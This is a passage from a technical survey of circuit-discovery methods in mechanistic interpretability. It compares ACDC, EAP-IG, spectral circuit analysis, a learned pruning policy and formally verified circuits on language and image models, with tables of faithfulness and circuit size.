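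| Pythia model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same number of edges | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 24% | 36% with 1.5 times the edges |
| 160M | 92% | 15% | 49% with 2 times |
| 410M | 96% | 9% | 58% with 3 times |
| 1B | 93% | 6% | 58% with 3 times |
| 1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% with 5 times |

They attribute the gap to disconnected edges in the EAP-IG circuits. ACDC also had an advantage because it tests the partly pruned model after each cut.

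**Target.** Elimadi also counted how many edges EAP-IG circuits need on the indirect-object task in the two further-trained copies of GPT-2 small.

| Faithfulness reached | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model seems to have the simpler mechanism, but at 95% its circuit takes up half of the graph and is eight times as large as the other model's. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the counts are rough, but this imprecision is far too small to explain the reversal.

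### Different circuits for the same task

If a method finds a different circuit each time, the method may be unstable, or the model may contain several circuits that reproduce the behaviour well enough. There is evidence for both. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that gradient-based attribution scores vary widely from input to input. Méloux and colleagues also trained small networks on Boolean functions, checked every possible circuit, and found that many different circuits reproduced a network without error. Because an exhaustive search has no sampling noise, these circuits must have been present in the network itself.

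Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same thing in language models. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training data, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts for each condition and model. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

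Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of the edges found in either, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. All five models had such a gap, of at most 3.2 percentage points.

The differences in edges between conditions had little effect on performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one band. The added edges showed little specialisation, improving accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Their remaining advantage on their own band was no longer significant when average activations replaced the corrupted ones. In the models above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% of the accuracy lost when using only the common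 edges.

In another test, residual-stream activations were copied from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, so the later layers could use activations from either band.

A test that never finds specialised circuits would give the same results. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that copying and recall used different components, and the same pipeline detected the difference.

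When a model has interchangeable routes, ACDC must keep some and cut others, and small differences between prompts can determine which it keeps. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts. A single run therefore can't show whether the model needs an edge or has a substitute for it. Keeping the edges that appeared in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

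EAP-IG circuits also showed no consistent advantage on their own band, although they shared only 28% to 60% of their edges with the ACDC circuits. Neither result rules out specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component, because the edges covered whole components at all positions.

### Circuits that are the same for every task

Li and Subramani studied circuits of nodes, testing whether the same components recur from prompt to prompt and whether they matter more for their own task than for others. They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they kept the top-scoring 10% of attention heads and MLPs. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept on at least half of its prompts.

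With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78.4% for RelP. The circuits are quite stable by this measure, but the average for EAP-IG fell to 38.5% under the strictest rule, which keeps only components that appear on every prompt.

The selected edges are hardly specific to their task. Zeroing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but less consistent across prompts. Only about 4% of a prompt's neurons recurred in the task's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

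The choice of unit explains much of the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, and a 10% circuit has room for 23 of these 234 components. EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLPs, so circuits for different tasks had to share most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the other three was a head that mostly attends to the start of the text.

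Even the components found in only one of two tasks' circuits were mostly not specific to that task. Addition was the exception, since removing the components exclusive to its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

Li and Subramani did not test edges. Two tasks could use the same MLP through different edges, and a node circuit would not show the difference. Their results are still a good reason to compare an edge circuit with circuits for unrelated tasks. None of the benchmark's measures requires this comparison.

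### Rankings from paraphrases

Three approaches from 2026 try to avoid particular weaknesses of attribution scores, and they reach very different sizes of model. *Beyond Patching* deals with the corrupted prompts, which take effort to design and affect which circuit one finds. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses 100 prompts per task with five paraphrases of each:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over each prompt's paraphrases.
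2. For each layer, and separately for attention and MLPs, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that contain 95% of the squared gradients.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by how much of those directions lies in its weights, divided by its number of weights.
4. Multiply by how closely the gradients from different prompts agree in direction within that part of the layer.

The paper compared this ranking with EAP and EAP-IG on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, by corrupting the top-ranked heads and recording how quickly the metric fell. The new method did about as well, and did better on four of the six main tasks when ten heads or fewer were corrupted. On the indirect-object task, its top ten heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found, but so were EAP-IG's. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients alone was about as bad as ranking them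 at random.

This comparison covers only attention heads. Extending the method to edges would be hard because an edge has no weights of its own, since a head uses the same output matrix for every later node it feeds. The gradients also come from uncorrupted prompts, so a saturated attention weight downstream could still hide an important head.

The results on task specificity differ from Li and Subramani's. Nine units in the first three layers mattered for all twelve tasks, but one pair of heads affected the two number-comparison tasks far more than a random pair did and had little effect on most of the others. Task-specific components may therefore exist even where they fall outside the top 10% because MLPs rank higher.

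### A learned pruning policy

Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single policy that prunes GPT-2 small for many tasks. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all remaining edges out of one node, or stops. After each cut, one forward pass measures the faithfulness f of what is left, here based on KL divergence, and the reward is the change in

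w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of remaining edges and τ is the target. The first term rewards small circuits. The second has a large weight λ and penalises circuits that miss the target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks and applied it to seven new tasks. The table compares circuit sizes at a faithfulness of about 0.9. The policy had some extra training for the last three tasks.

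| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 |
| Pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 3,000 | 290 |
| Country's capital | 113 (faithfulness only 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit that reached the target on nine of the ten tasks Khadka compared. It needed between 3,400 and 20,000 forward passes per task, while applying the policy took about 2,500. But training the policy took about 600,000 passes, so the policy would have to replace ACDC on more than 100 new tasks to save compute. With the extra training, the policy never saves compute, because that training takes another 40,000 passes per task, more than ACDC uses.

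The policy is more useful as a check on attribution scores. On nine of the ten tasks, its circuit was at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges. Between 30% and 50% of the circuit's edges scored too low to be in that set, and removing them lowered faithfulness on nine tasks. The policy still can't recover an edge outside the initial 3,000. Khadka had to leave out induction, the copying of earlier sequences, because a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges. Khadka tested only GPT-2 small, and larger models have many more edges.

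### Circuits with guarantees

Every faithfulness score so far comes from a finite set of prompts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a continuous region. For an image x, the requirement is

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of x

To check whether a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, one method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, then uses a neural network verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The search for a circuit removes one component at a time and accepts a removal only if the verifier can prove that the difference stays within the bound.

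The table compares this with a version of the same search that checks only sampled inputs. Components are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Components, sampled | Provably robust, sampled | Components, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
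| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All certified circuits meet the requirement, and they are only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues did the same for replacement values, requiring the circuit to work when activations outside it are replaced with any that a range of inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements passed.

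They also prove when a circuit cannot be made smaller. Suppose a network outputs the exclusive or of six components, the first three compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the full network outputs x₂. The circuit with those three components is correct, and removing any one of them breaks it. But the two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing both leaves a smaller correct circuit. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop before finding the smaller circuit.

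This can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Circuits in language models can violate that condition. For example, Zhang, Dong and colleagues' EAP-IG circuit got worse with more edges. Hadad and colleagues show that the condition holds if a circuit must pass both robustness tests, the replacement values cover at least the same inputs, and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed.

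Their experiments used small image networks from verification competitions and did not include edge attribution patching or any language model. They acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.
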